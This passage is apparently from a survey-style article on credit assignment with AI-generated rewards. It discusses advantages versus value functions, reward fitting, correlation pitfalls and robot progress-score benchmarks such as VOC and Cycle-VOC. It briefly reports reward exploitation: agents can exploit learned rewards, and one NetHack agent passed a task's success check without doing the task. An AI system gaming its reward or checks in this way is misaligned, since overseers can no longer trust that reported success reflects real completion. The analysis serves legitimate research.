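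Jia and colleagues' main theorem raises a different doubt about step rewards, that they may not be needed at all. In the least-squares fit described earlier, many reward functions can fit the same returns, but any that fits well also predicts the total return of other policies, provided that the data cover the states and actions those policies use. This holds because what happens after a state depends only on that state. If the fitted reward's errors before a state varied from episode to episode, its errors afterward couldn't reliably cancel them, and the totals would be wrong. Learning from total returns alone therefore takes at most polynomially more episodes, in the length of the task, than learning from true step rewards.

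The theorem applies to learning from recorded data, not exploration, and has few implications for computation. It is also less reassuring for language models because their state is usually the whole text so far. Covering every state therefore means covering every trajectory, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in a related analysis.

### Whose progress to measure

Any policy's advantage is safe to use as a reward, but some policies' advantages are much more useful than others. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) study this for language models that solve maths problems step by step. They measure a step's progress by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer. This change is an advantage and, as in RUDDER, the difference between two consecutive Q-values. The chance depends on which policy finishes the solution. They call that policy the prover and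 the policy in training the base policy.

Their first argument for advantages concerns search, where a program keeps only the most promising partial solutions. In their example, ranking by Q keeps a solution whose last step lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one whose last step raised it by 0.20. The program has confused a good step with a good starting position. For the current policy the solution it kept is still the more likely to succeed, so this is an argument for exploring more widely, and Setlur and colleagues accordingly combine the two measures. Each step gets the weight

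Q_π(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a)

where π is the base policy, μ is the prover and α sets the prover's influence.

The base policy can't usefully be its own prover. Standard policy-gradient training already makes each action more or less likely according to its advantage under the current policy. If the prover μ is the same as the base policy π, the extra term repeats this signal and only multiplies the update by 1 + α.

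A very weak prover fails from almost every state and a very strong one succeeds from almost every state, so the advantages under both are close to zero. For example, if a model wastes a step restating the question, a strong prover can solve the problem equally well before and after that step, so the step's advantage is zero but its Q-value is high. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on the Q-values of strong provers, the models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

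One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let the base policy try K times and keep the best answer. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ, assuming a perfect checker. For example, if two possible steps leave the base policy with success chances of 0.2 and 0.4, K = 4 raises them to 0.59 and 0.87, and the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.28. With K = 32, both chances are above 0.999, so the gap is less than 0.001. In search experiments with a small version of Gemma, Google's open language model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

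Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement from one small training update, assuming exact values. The bound is larger when the prover's advantages differ more across the base policy's actions, and when the prover and base policy agree more about which actions are good. A prover weaker than the base policy can meet both conditions. In their search experiments, the largest Gemma model (27 billion parameters) did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover. They also report gains from using the prover's advantages in training.

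However, their weighting lacks the guarantee that Jia and colleagues proved, because it credits an action with its own prover advantage but not with those of later actions. If it included the later ones, the total would be Q_π(s, a) − V_μ(s), which ranks the actions as Q_π does. The immediate advantage adds new information because it leaves out the later advantages. In the task with two rooms, suppose π already makes the best choice in each room. Going left then has the weight 1 + α × 0, and going right has 2/3 + α × 1/2. With α above 2/3, the agent goes right, which is the worse move. The prover from that task would be a bad choice by Setlur and colleagues' criterion, since it ranks the first moves differently from the base policy.

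### Learning an advantage by accident

Designers can also accidentally use an advantage as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers reward functions fitted to people's choices between short clips of behaviour. This method usually assumes that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues think people are more likely to judge by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones.

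Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps. One agent walks straight towards the goal and the other walks directly away from it. Both collect −2, so under the usual assumption people should have no preference. But the first agent ends two steps closer to the goal and the second ends two steps farther away, so the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4.

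Regret is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages. If people choose by regret, a reward function fitted to their choices estimates the optimal advantage. An exact estimate is harmless as a reward because it equals the reward that shaping with V* produces. The best policy is then the same whatever discount the designer chooses. In 100 small simulated tasks, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

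Errors can undo this. Suppose the fitted function equals the advantage in the key-and-door task plus a constant c. Finishing takes three steps and earns about 2.71c, while waiting forever earns 10c − 0.81, so waiting is better when c exceeds about 0.11. The fitted function still ranks the two actions correctly at every stage, and if all the clips have the same length, adding c doesn't change how well it fits the preferences.

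Knox and colleagues tested this kind of failure on 90 small grid worlds without discounting. If some loop that returns the agent to its starting state has a positive total reward, the agent can gain by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going. The researchers compared learning from the fitted function as a reward with taking the action it scores highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loops' total rewards correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

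Including clips that continue after the end of an episode, where nothing more happens, brought the best score in each state closer to zero and reduced the problem. But Knox and colleagues prefer to take the highest-scored action directly, because a constant error doesn't change which action scores highest. They simulated all the preferences in their experiments from the regret model, so the results don't show whether people actually judge by regret.

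That partial reassurance doesn't extend to the AI feedback rewards described earlier, which come from comparisons of single observations rather than clips that include actions. A judge that sees only where the agent is can assess how promising the situation looks, but not whether the last action was a mistake, so the fitted scores are closer to a value function than to an advantage.

### A correlation of 0.99 with every choice wrong

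Even when a designer uses scores only to compare options, a high correlation can hide systematic mistakes. For example, in a task where the agent chooses between two next states at each of three stages, a scorer could get the general level right but rank the worse option higher every time.

| Stage | True values of the two options | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.08 and 0.12 |
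| Middle | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| Late | 0.92 and 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The linear correlation over the six states is about 0.99, yet an agent that picks the higher score chooses wrongly at every stage. The variance of the true values explains how this can happen. Differences between stages contribute 0.1067 and differences between the options within a stage contribute 0.0004. Since the scorer gets the first part right and reverses the second, the correlation is

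(0.1067 − 0.0004) / (0.1067 + 0.0004) = 0.99

The rank correlation is lower, at 0.83, but with ten such stages it would rise above 0.98.

A scorer can also give the better option the higher score at every stage and still have a strongly negative correlation overall. If it gives the early options 0.92 and 0.88 and the late ones 0.12 and 0.08, the correlation is −0.99.

A useful check would compare several actions from the same state and count how often the value estimate ranks the best one first. Scores for consecutive steps of one solution don't provide this comparison. For example, Li and Li train a PRM to rank the steps within a solution, on the theory that each correct step raises the chance of success and each wrong one lowers it. A model could learn that ranking well and still be unreliable at ranking two alternatives for the next step.

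If the designer uses the swapped scores as a potential, they can only slow learning down, but if the scores replace the reward, the agent cannot discover from later experience that they were wrong.

### The ordering condition

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when a step reward is safe. For each history (everything the agent has done and seen so far), take the set of actions that lead to the highest possible total of step rewards. Then take the set of actions that lead to the best possible final outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

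(best actions for the step rewards) ⊆ (best actions for the outcome)

at every history. Ties count as violations if they include an action that is worse for the outcome.

The proof takes a few lines because the condition nearly restates what "safe" means. The condition is useful because it shows that the totals that can follow each action must be in the right order, which single step scores can't establish. When the agent at the open door collects V* scores, advancing leads to a total of 1.11 and waiting leads to 10, so the condition fails even though the Goal has the highest score. With the shaped reward, advancing leads to a total of 0 and waiting leads to −0.10, so the condition holds.

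Wu and colleagues add a test for imperfect rewards. If the best action beats every worse one by at least some margin in outcome value, step-reward totals within half that margin of the true values still rank the best action first. In the key-and-door task the smallest margin is 0.081, so errors below 0.04 are harmless. In the example with swapped options, the margin is 0.04 and each score is off by 0.04, twice the limit. The test is stricter than necessary, since shaping can shift all the totals in a state by the same amount, however large, without changing their ranking.

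The researchers then tested whether trained agents behave as the condition predicts. The agent had to guess a hidden answer and could first call tools that gave noisy clues but carried a penalty. The task was small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Small Transformers (the neural networks behind language models) that learned from the final outcome came close to this policy. Those that learned from a score for immediate progress behaved more like a short-sighted rule that values a clue only by how much it would improve an immediate answer. A shaped reward with deliberate disturbances, designed to leave the best actions unchanged, also produced behaviour close to the best policy.

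In a further experiment, the researchers varied the weight given to later progress when scoring an action, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). They tested the agents on histories where the short-sighted rule and the best policy disagree. As this weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7, both the step-reward totals and the trained agents switched from mostly matching the short-sighted rule to mostly matching the best policy. The last violations of the ordering condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and the agents' behaviour barely changed after that. The contrast between outcome rewards and immediate progress scores also appeared in a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English.

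These experiments support the condition under favourable circumstances. The researchers wrote the progress scores by hand and built the disturbed reward so that it preserved the best actions, so the results don't show how often an AI model's own scores would meet the condition. Checking that directly requires knowing the best action at every history, which researchers can compute only for small tasks.

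## Measured correlations in games and simulated control

Nobody can compute the best action for every situation in a game as large as NetHack, so an easier check is to compare an AI model's scores with the value function of a trained agent. Klissarov and colleagues did this in three environments, and their results are the main source of the claim that AI-generated step rewards resemble good value functions.

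### From comparisons to a trained agent

The agents trained on four sets of tasks. MiniWob-Hard consists of five web tasks, such as ticking checkboxes, counting shapes and playing tic-tac-toe. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word and coloured feedback shows which letters are right. NetHack has long episodes and a dungeon that changes from game to game. MetaWorld simulates a robot arm that has to open a drawer, push a ball into a goal or sweep an object into a hole.

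Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, compared pairs of text observations for the first three. PaliGemma, a small Google model that takes images as well as text, compared camera images for MetaWorld. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to these comparisons, trained an agent on it without tuning the training settings, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subtasks, explains why comparisons may work better than direct scores. A language model that scores one state at a time may reliably detect success, but its scores are often too coarse to show how good that state is relative to the alternatives.

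The researchers prompted the model for something close to a value. For the web tasks, Wordle and NetHack, the model had to choose the description most likely to "make some progress towards the goal". The NetHack prompt also included advice to kill monsters, collect gold and go down stairs, and the Wordle prompt included an explanation of the colours. For MetaWorld, the model had to judge whether each image satisfied the task. Some of the resemblance to a value function may therefore come from the researchers' advice.

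The agents did about as well with these rewards as with human-designed ones, averaging 89.93 and 86.3 out of 100, respectively. The MetaWorld part of the first average comes from a PaliGemma model that the researchers had fine-tuned, so it doesn't describe the released model. Klissarov and colleagues present the comparison as context, not as evidence that AI feedback is better, because an expert can always add more knowledge to a reward.

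Choosing actions was much harder for language models than judging progress. When GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, picked the actions itself, it matched the AI-feedback agents only on the web tasks. In a separate test, language models predicted the next observation correctly 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model can apparently recognise a promising situation, which requires something like V, without having the Q or advantage estimates needed to tell which action leads there.

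In MetaWorld, reward code written by GPT-4o led to a success rate of 79% when the prompt included an expert demonstration and 0% when it didn't. AI feedback from PaliGemma led to 72% without a demonstration. In another comparison with a million samples from the environment, a language model trained to copy an expert's actions succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 72% for AI feedback, but training it took roughly 350 times as much computation.

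### A score that rises at the key and the door

To illustrate credit assignment, Klissarov and colleagues plotted the fitted reward over one episode of DoorKey, the grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The reward marked picking up the key and opening the door as important steps. An agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent that received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal.

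They describe this as a form of reward redistribution and cite RUDDER, but the resemblance is loose. RUDDER keeps each episode's total reward the same, whereas the AI feedback reward adds the score of the current observation at every step, so an agent could collect more reward by waiting at the open door than by finishing.

The DoorKey agent did finish, and the researchers do not investigate why. Negative scores may have helped. The chart's scale runs from −7.5 to 10, and if the early observations scored below zero, the agent would have lost reward by lingering there. This would not stop it from lingering later, where the scores are positive.

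The learning curve also can't separate credit assignment from exploration. The agent with the AI feedback reward gets useful feedback from its first few moves, so it may find the goal sooner than the agent with the sparse reward. A fairer test of credit assignment would give both agents the same successful episodes and compare how quickly they learn from them.

### The correlations with value functions

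For Wordle, Klissarov and colleagues wrote a near-optimal policy in code and estimated its value function by Monte Carlo. The fitted reward correlated almost perfectly with this value function, and less strongly with the value functions of worse policies. For NetHack and MetaWorld, they used the value function of a learning agent at different points in training, and the correlation again rose as the agent improved. The vertical axes of the two charts end at about 0.6 for NetHack and 0.8 for MetaWorld, so the correlation was lower than in Wordle.

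In all three environments, the learned reward correlated more strongly with the value function than with the environment's own reward. This is easy to achieve where the environment's reward is sparse, because even a score that tracks progress perfectly correlates weakly with a sparse reward. For example, if a score rises by 1 at each of 30 steps, and the environment gives a reward of 1 at the last step and 0 before it, the correlation between the two is only 0.31.

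The Wordle result is the most convincing because the value function comes from a known policy rather than an agent's own estimate. But Wordle is an unusually easy case. The player can't wait or go back, and every guess adds information, so later positions in a well-played game are usually worth more. A reward that only distinguishes early positions from late ones may therefore correlate highly with value. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the reward is higher for the better of two guesses from the same position, which positions they compared, or whether they used linear or rank correlation.

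In NetHack and MetaWorld, there is a possible circularity as well. The researchers don't state which reward these agents learned from. If it was the AI feedback reward, the comparison is between a score and a forecast of the same score. Suppose that scores average zero and that each is, on average, 0.9 times the one before it. With a discount of 0.9, the expected sum of the current and future scores is then

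score × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = score / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 × score

The correlation is exactly 1, whatever the scores measure. Agents trained on the environment's reward would avoid this problem.

Even without circularity, a rising correlation is ambiguous. Klissarov and colleagues interpret it to mean that the AI model's judgements fit skilled play better than clumsy play. But an agent's estimates of its own value function are also poor early in training, and noisy estimates lower any correlation. The Wordle experiment favours the first interpretation, because no agent had to learn the values used there.

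### Eldrow and sweep-into

Klissarov and colleagues also changed Wordle's colour code and called the result Eldrow. In Eldrow, the same language model's judgements correlated very poorly with the optimal value function, on a chart whose scale runs only from −0.4 to 0.2. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt brought the correlation back to its earlier level. The near-perfect result in Wordle therefore depends on the model knowing the rules, from its training or from the prompt.

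The researchers looked for a warning sign in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Llama 3's perplexity was 6.97 on a description of Eldrow's rules and 5.06 on a description of the standard rules. They describe this difference as not very large, although it accompanied a collapse in the correlation. A designer who doesn't know the true value function could easily miss such a warning.

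In the MetaWorld task Sweep-into, the arm sweeps an object into a hole. Agents trained on PaliGemma's judgements succeeded only 15% of the time, and PaliGemma's perplexity on captions of the task's images was 16.03. The researchers then fine-tuned PaliGemma on captions written by GPT-4o. About 100 captioned images were enough to improve the agents' performance significantly, with little decline in PaliGemma's results on general tests. Fine-tuning PaliGemma to control the arm directly could also improve performance, but any significant gain came with the loss of its earlier knowledge.

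These two experiments come close to testing whether the correlation matters. The researchers had both a poorly correlated and a well correlated reward for Eldrow, but they report no agents trained on either. In sweep-into, they trained agents before and after improving the judge but don't report how the correlation changed. Measuring the correlation and training agents on each reward in the same task would show whether agents learn faster as the correlation rises. Comparing results across environments can't answer this, because there are only three and they differ in almost everything else.

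*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) has a more suitable design. It used a language model to write many reward functions for a racing game, measured how each correlated with a reference reward on a varied set of trajectories, and compared these correlations with the agents' finishing places. The reference was the reward of GT Sophy, an existing racing agent, rather than a value function, so the study does not test whether AI-generated rewards track good value functions.

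A brief search turned up no repeat of the value-function measurements with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models might well do better. Replacing Llama 3 with Qwen 2.5, another open model, barely changed the agents' performance, but replacing PaliGemma with Llama 3.2-V improved it significantly in MetaWorld. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that PaliGemma gave inconsistent judgements because it didn't understand the tasks well enough. They also warn that an AI model may miss milestones when progress is subtle.

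### What the visit count does in NetHack

The NetHack agents did not receive the fitted score itself. Klissarov and colleagues took over the set-up of Motif, their earlier agent, which uses the reward

r(o) ∝ score(o) / N(o)³

N(o) is the number of times the agent has seen the observation in the current episode. The reward for the second visit is an eighth of the reward for the first, and the reward for the third is a twenty-seventh of it.

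The count was meant to encourage exploration, but it also removes most of the incentive to wait. In the key-and-door task with V* scores as the reward, it cuts the return from waiting forever at the open door from 9.90 to about 1.95, below the 2.70 for finishing, because all the later visits together add less than a fifth of the reward from the first. (Waiting once and then finishing still returns slightly more, 2.71.) The success in NetHack is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe when the agent receives it in full at every step. It is also hard to separate the contribution of the AI model's judgements from that of the push towards new observations. The correlation was measured on the score before the division.

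The researchers then tried to do without the count, since counting observations is impractical in many settings. They showed Llama 3 pairs of short sequences instead of single observations, and say they changed the prompt to discourage repetition. The prompt in their appendix for this experiment is worded the same as the standard one, so the effect of the change is hard to judge. The new approach worked about as well as the count, but only under two further conditions.

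The model had to keep making new comparisons while the agent learned. When all comparisons were collected beforehand, performance collapsed. The researchers think this happened because the agent's policy kept changing, so a fixed reward was applied to situations that were rare or absent in the data it was fitted to. In an appendix, they treat the score as the heuristic in heuristic-guided learning and similarly conclude that it needs updating on states the current agent visits.

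The other condition was that the reward could depend on earlier observations. A Markovian reward, which depends only on the current observation, did equally badly. It can't distinguish an agent that has just discovered a room from one that has walked in and out of it fifty times. The visit count had supplied this missing history. Even with the visit count, agents can exploit a learned reward, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Motif passed the success check of one NetHack task without completing the task.

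### Paying for a change in score

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, tested the alternative that the theory recommends, which is to pay for changes in a score. (They are a different team from the Lin and colleagues who split episodes in two.) They asked language models to rank pairs of consecutive states, fitted a Bradley-Terry score σ to the rankings and gave the agent

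r = σ(current state) − σ(previous state)

They compared this with using σ itself as the reward, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tests included three simulated robots and three grid worlds, which had zero, one and two locked doors respectively.

The researchers knew the correct ranking of states in the grid worlds, so they could measure how often the fitted score ordered neighbouring states correctly (guessing would give 0.50).

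| Grid world | Llama 3 (8B) | Mixtral | Llama 3 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One lock | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Two locks | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Agents rewarded for the change in score learned fastest and finished with the highest reward when the rankings came from GPT-4 or the larger Llama model. No agent learned to solve the worlds with locks using rankings from the two weaker models, regardless of how the researchers converted the score into reward.

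A score can have a very high correlation even if its accuracy on neighbours is 0.74. Suppose a path has 20 equally spaced stages and the score equals the stage number plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the score ranks 74% of neighbouring pairs correctly, its correlation with the stage number is about 0.98. If it ranks 97% correctly, the correlation is about 0.998. Mixtral's errors may not have followed this pattern, but the calculation shows that usable and useless scores can have very similar correlations.

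Another experiment by Lin and colleagues tests the form of the reward separately from the quality of the scores. In the world with one lock, they fitted the score to correct rankings and subtracted various fixed penalties from the reward at each step. Agents rewarded for the change in score learned under a range of penalties, but many of the penalties kept agents rewarded with the score itself from learning. Taking the difference between two scores cancels their arbitrary zero point, so the penalty no longer has to correct for it. Each setting had only three runs, but the result agrees with the theory.

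The method resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount and replaces the environment's reward instead of adding to it. Without a discount, a slow route to the goal earns as much as a quick one, so the researchers still needed a step penalty or a discount. More seriously, if the score ranks a dead end above the goal, the agent has a reason to go there, which potential-based shaping would rule out.

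Lin and colleagues also asked the language model to rank the same pair of states several times. If it ranks each state higher half the time, the two get the same score and moving between them gives no reward. Uncertainty therefore makes the reward sparser rather than misleading. In a simulation of the world with two locks, ten rankings per pair raised agents' return from zero to nearly the best possible, although each ranking was right only 60% of the time. The simulated errors were random, however, and repeating a question can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. With real rankings from Mixtral, agents learned faster and got higher rewards in all four tests when each pair was ranked five times, most clearly in the world with one lock.

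The advantage was less clear for the simulated robots. The researchers call the changes insignificant overall, and using the score itself as the reward worked better for Hopper, the one-legged robot, when the rankings came from the weaker models. They attribute this to the prompt, which asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. The weaker models rewarded it for moving faster instead of just moving forward.

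### Letting the returns set the weights

A language model can also help with credit assignment without judging how good a state is. In *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a program that computes about five factors relevant to the task. For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, these include torso height, postural stability and joint forces. A neural network then turns the factors into step rewards using the least-squares fit described earlier, but its input is these factors instead of the whole state.

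In the paper's example of why the choice of factors matters, an agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door, but a light switch is easier to reach. Early in training, most successful episodes happen to include switching on the light, so an ordinary fit may reward the agent for doing so. A language model that understands the task would leave the light out of the factors.

Qu and colleagues hid the step rewards in simulated robot tasks and tasks with several agents, and revealed only their sum at the end. They could therefore compare GPT-4o's factors with the true step rewards. The table gives the average linear correlation, with the number of variables in brackets.

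| Task | Raw state variables | GPT-4o's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents cover six landmarks | 0.02 (26) | 0.50 (5.6) |
| Six predators chase prey | 0.01 (28) | 0.12 (5.4) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.22 (17) | 0.53 (4.8) |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.20 (376) | 0.49 (5.6) |

These correlations are with a reward, so they don't measure resemblance to a value function. They also describe single factors, not the final reward. In the predator task, the average correlation is only 0.12, but the method beat the other return-decomposition methods there. The network can combine several weakly correlated factors into a good reward.

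The final rewards were much more accurate than those from earlier methods. In HalfCheetah, the average error was 0.7, compared with 9.6 for an ordinary least-squares fit. Agents trained on them often did as well as agents that received the true step rewards, and sometimes better. When GPT-4o designed the whole reward function, including how to combine the factors, the agents did consistently worse. GPT-4o seems to have been better at choosing what to measure than at deciding how much weight to give each factor.

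The method fails if the program leaves out something important, because reweighting the other factors cannot make up for it. Qu and colleagues prove that fewer variables make the reward easier to learn, but the proof assumes that the factors contain everything the true reward depends on. The program also has to run, and between 0% and 40% of the programs ran without a checking step that returned errors to GPT-4o.

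Since GPT-4o may have seen the standard tasks in its training data, the researchers invented a new one, in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle without hitting obstacles. The method again beat the others and performed nearly as well as training on the true step rewards. Unlike the language model in the first Eldrow test, GPT-4o had a full description of the task and of what each number in the state meant.

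Qu and colleagues also tested their method on HalfCheetah with a single pass-or-fail result at the end, based on whether the robot had travelled more than 500 units. The method still did better than the alternatives, although a pass-or-fail result doesn't suit a least-squares fit. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's factors correlate more strongly with completing the task, but did not measure that correlation.

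## Robot progress scores and the problem of correlation with time

Klissarov and colleagues could compare an AI model's scores with a value function because their agents learned one in simulation. Nobody has such a function for a real robot that folds clothes or loads plates into a rack. But researchers have videos of people doing these tasks with remote-controlled robots, so they use each frame's time in a successful video as a stand-in for the frame's value.

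*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains when this works. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and its actions have predictable results. Without a discount, V* is then minus the number of steps still needed. In a perfect video demonstration of 100 steps, V* is −100 at the start, −60 after 40 steps and 0 at the end. A discount changes the spacing of these values but not their order. Ranking the video's frames by time therefore also ranks them by V*. The argument covers only the states that an optimal robot passes through, which excludes most of what a robot does while learning.

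### Value-order correlation

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames. A researcher takes frames from a successful video, gets a progress score for each one, and computes the rank correlation between the scores and the frames' positions. For example, if five frames score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the scores have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, while the positions are 1 to 5. With n frames, and d as the difference between a frame's two ranks,

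VOC = 1 − 6 Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Scores that always rise give a VOC of 1, scores that always fall give −1, and random scores give about 0 on average. The model's overall VOC is the average over many videos. Some researchers also call the linear correlation VOC, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

VOC comes from GVL, a method that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024. GVL uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to score how complete the task is in each frame of a video. The model receives the frames in shuffled order. With the original order, it could output 10%, 20%, 30% and so on without using the images, because most videos of a task show steady progress. After shuffling, the fourth image may be the first frame of the video, so the model has to base each score on what the image shows. The researcher then puts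 the scores back in the original order and computes the VOC.

This is a hard test. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran GVL with GPT-5 mini on videos from unfamiliar robots and scenes and found a VOC, measured as a linear correlation, of only 0.21. Their own model, Robometer, reached 0.94, but it receives the frames in order.

### A clock gets a perfect score

A model with access to the order of the frames can get a perfect VOC without using the images. If it gives frame 1 a score of 1, frame 2 a score of 2, and so on, its VOC is 1 on every video, including those in which the robot drops the object or never moves.

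A score that only counts frames is useless as a reward. It rises by one each frame whatever the agent does, so rewarding the change in score gives every action the same reward. Rewarding the full score only encourages the agent to make the episode last longer.

An accurate judge can have a lower VOC than the clock. Suppose a robot moving a cup to a shelf drops it and picks it up again. Over eight frames, the true progress is 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 15%, 45%, 70% and 100%. A judge that reports exactly these numbers has a VOC of 0.81. Testing only on smooth demonstrations avoids this penalty, but it also removes the cases that would distinguish an accurate judge from a clock.

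*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, likewise points out that any score that rises with time passes the frame-order test. Many models learn from time labels. The usual training target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, so a high VOC on new videos may show mainly that the model has learned to reproduce its labels.

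### Playing the video backwards

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) plays each successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence to test whether scores merely track elapsed time. The robot undoes its work in the second half, so the scores should rise and then fall. Cycle-VOC is the average of two rank correlations, one with rising progress in the first half and one with falling progress in the second. Scores that only track elapsed time get correlations of 1 and −1, so their Cycle-VOC is 0.

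RoboValue covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. The table gives the results for the 17 models that the researchers tested without a demonstration of the task. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are general-purpose models, and the others are models or methods for judging robots.

| Model | VOC | Rank | Cycle-VOC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
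| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 2 | 0.83 | 4 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 3 | 0.25 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 4 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 6 | 0.81 | 7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 7 | 0.43 | 11 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 8 | 0.44 | 10 |
| TOPReward-8B | 0.82 | 9 | 0.39 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.80 | 10 | 0.76 | 8 |
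| RynnValue-8B | 0.74 | 11 | 0.83 | 5 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.73 | 12 | 0.82 | 6 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 0.51 | 13 | 0.47 | 9 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.29 | 14 | 0.26 | 14 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.20 | 15 | 0.37 | 13 |
| VLAC-2B | 0.09 | 16 | 0.10 | 16 |
| LIV | 0.08 | 17 | 0.08 | 17 |
| Clock | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

TOPReward-32B falls from third place to fifteenth. If its forward half scored the same as in the ordinary VOC test, its correlation in the backward half was about −0.43, so its scores tended to keep rising while the robot undid the task. TOPReward's score is the log-probability that a vision-language model answers "True" when asked whether the video shows the task completed. This may explain the result, because the video still includes the completed task after the rewind. The larger version of TOPReward has a higher VOC than the smaller one but a lower Cycle-VOC.

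LIV scores each image separately, so it gives a frame the same score in both directions, and its two results are equal. This means it can't use elapsed time, but its scores barely track progress.

The clock also does well on some of RoboValue's other tests. It gets a perfect result for stability, which favors scores that change steadily, and it beats every model on a test of whether a subtask earns similar credit when the order of subtasks changes. The models often fail this test. In a tea-set task, for example, one model gave much more credit for placing the cup when the robot did it last instead of first. An agent trained on such scores would learn that the same action is worth more at the end of an episode.

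Cycle-VOC is also an imperfect test of Robometer, whose training includes rewound videos similar to those in the test. Reversed motion can look unnatural too, so a model might detect the reversal without identifying which part of the task the robot has undone.

### Removing the clock during training

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, try to prevent the model from learning a clock in the first place. RynnValue looks at eight frames from a video and predicts how many seconds remain until the robot completes the task. The researchers identified three shortcuts that would let it do so without understanding the images, and changed the training to block each one:

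- The model could use a frame's place in the sequence. They therefore put half of the training sequences in random order and let the others jump backwards now and then.
- Evenly spaced frames have answers that form a simple series, such as 14, 12 and 10 seconds. They therefore choose frames at irregular intervals.
- The model could extrapolate from its estimates for earlier frames. They therefore separate the special tokens that produce these estimates, so that each group can use the images and the instruction but not another frame's estimate.

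They measured the effect on the Robometer researchers' test set of 976 videos, which show failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. RynnValue-8B scored 0.70, compared with 0.16 without shuffling and 0.21 with evenly spaced frames. If there are no ties, 0.70 means it ranked 85% of pairs correctly, and 0.16 means 58%, not much better than guessing. Separating the estimates mattered less, since the model still scored 0.61 without it.

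However, judging progress sometimes requires knowing what happened earlier. Liu, Wen and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches for a drawer and later pulls its arm back after placing an object. The two moments can look identical, although the first is four steps from the end and the second is one. A model given only the current image will predict the average, 2.5 steps. Earlier frames would resolve the ambiguity, but they also let the model estimate how much time has passed.

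RoboValue includes long tasks in which similar scenes recur. On these tasks, the rank correlation between progress scores and time was −0.25 for RynnValue-8B and 0.02 for Robometer, even though both models receive earlier frames. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.90 when prompted to keep credit for completed steps and withdraw it for steps the robot had undone, and TOPReward-32B reached 0.91. A score that simply rose with time would get 1, so a high correlation on these tasks is convincing only if the model also has a high Cycle-VOC, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora do.

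### Learning from failed attempts

RoboValue also contains real mistakes, after which the robot recovers, fails to recover or carries on. A good score should fall when the mistake happens. Random scores would fall about half the time. Robometer's scores fell in 49% to 57% of cases, depending on what the robot did next, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell in 54% to 66%. The researchers also checked whether scores moved in the right direction at every stage of the mistake and its aftermath. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores did so in 33% of cases, compared with 17% for random scores. Among models without a demonstration, RoboFAC-7B did best, at 34%, although its VOC was only 0.20.

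One explanation is that successful demonstrations contain few mistakes to learn from. Failed attempts are plentiful, but elapsed time is a poor label for progress in them. For example, a robot that drops a cup halfway through a video has not made 50% progress.

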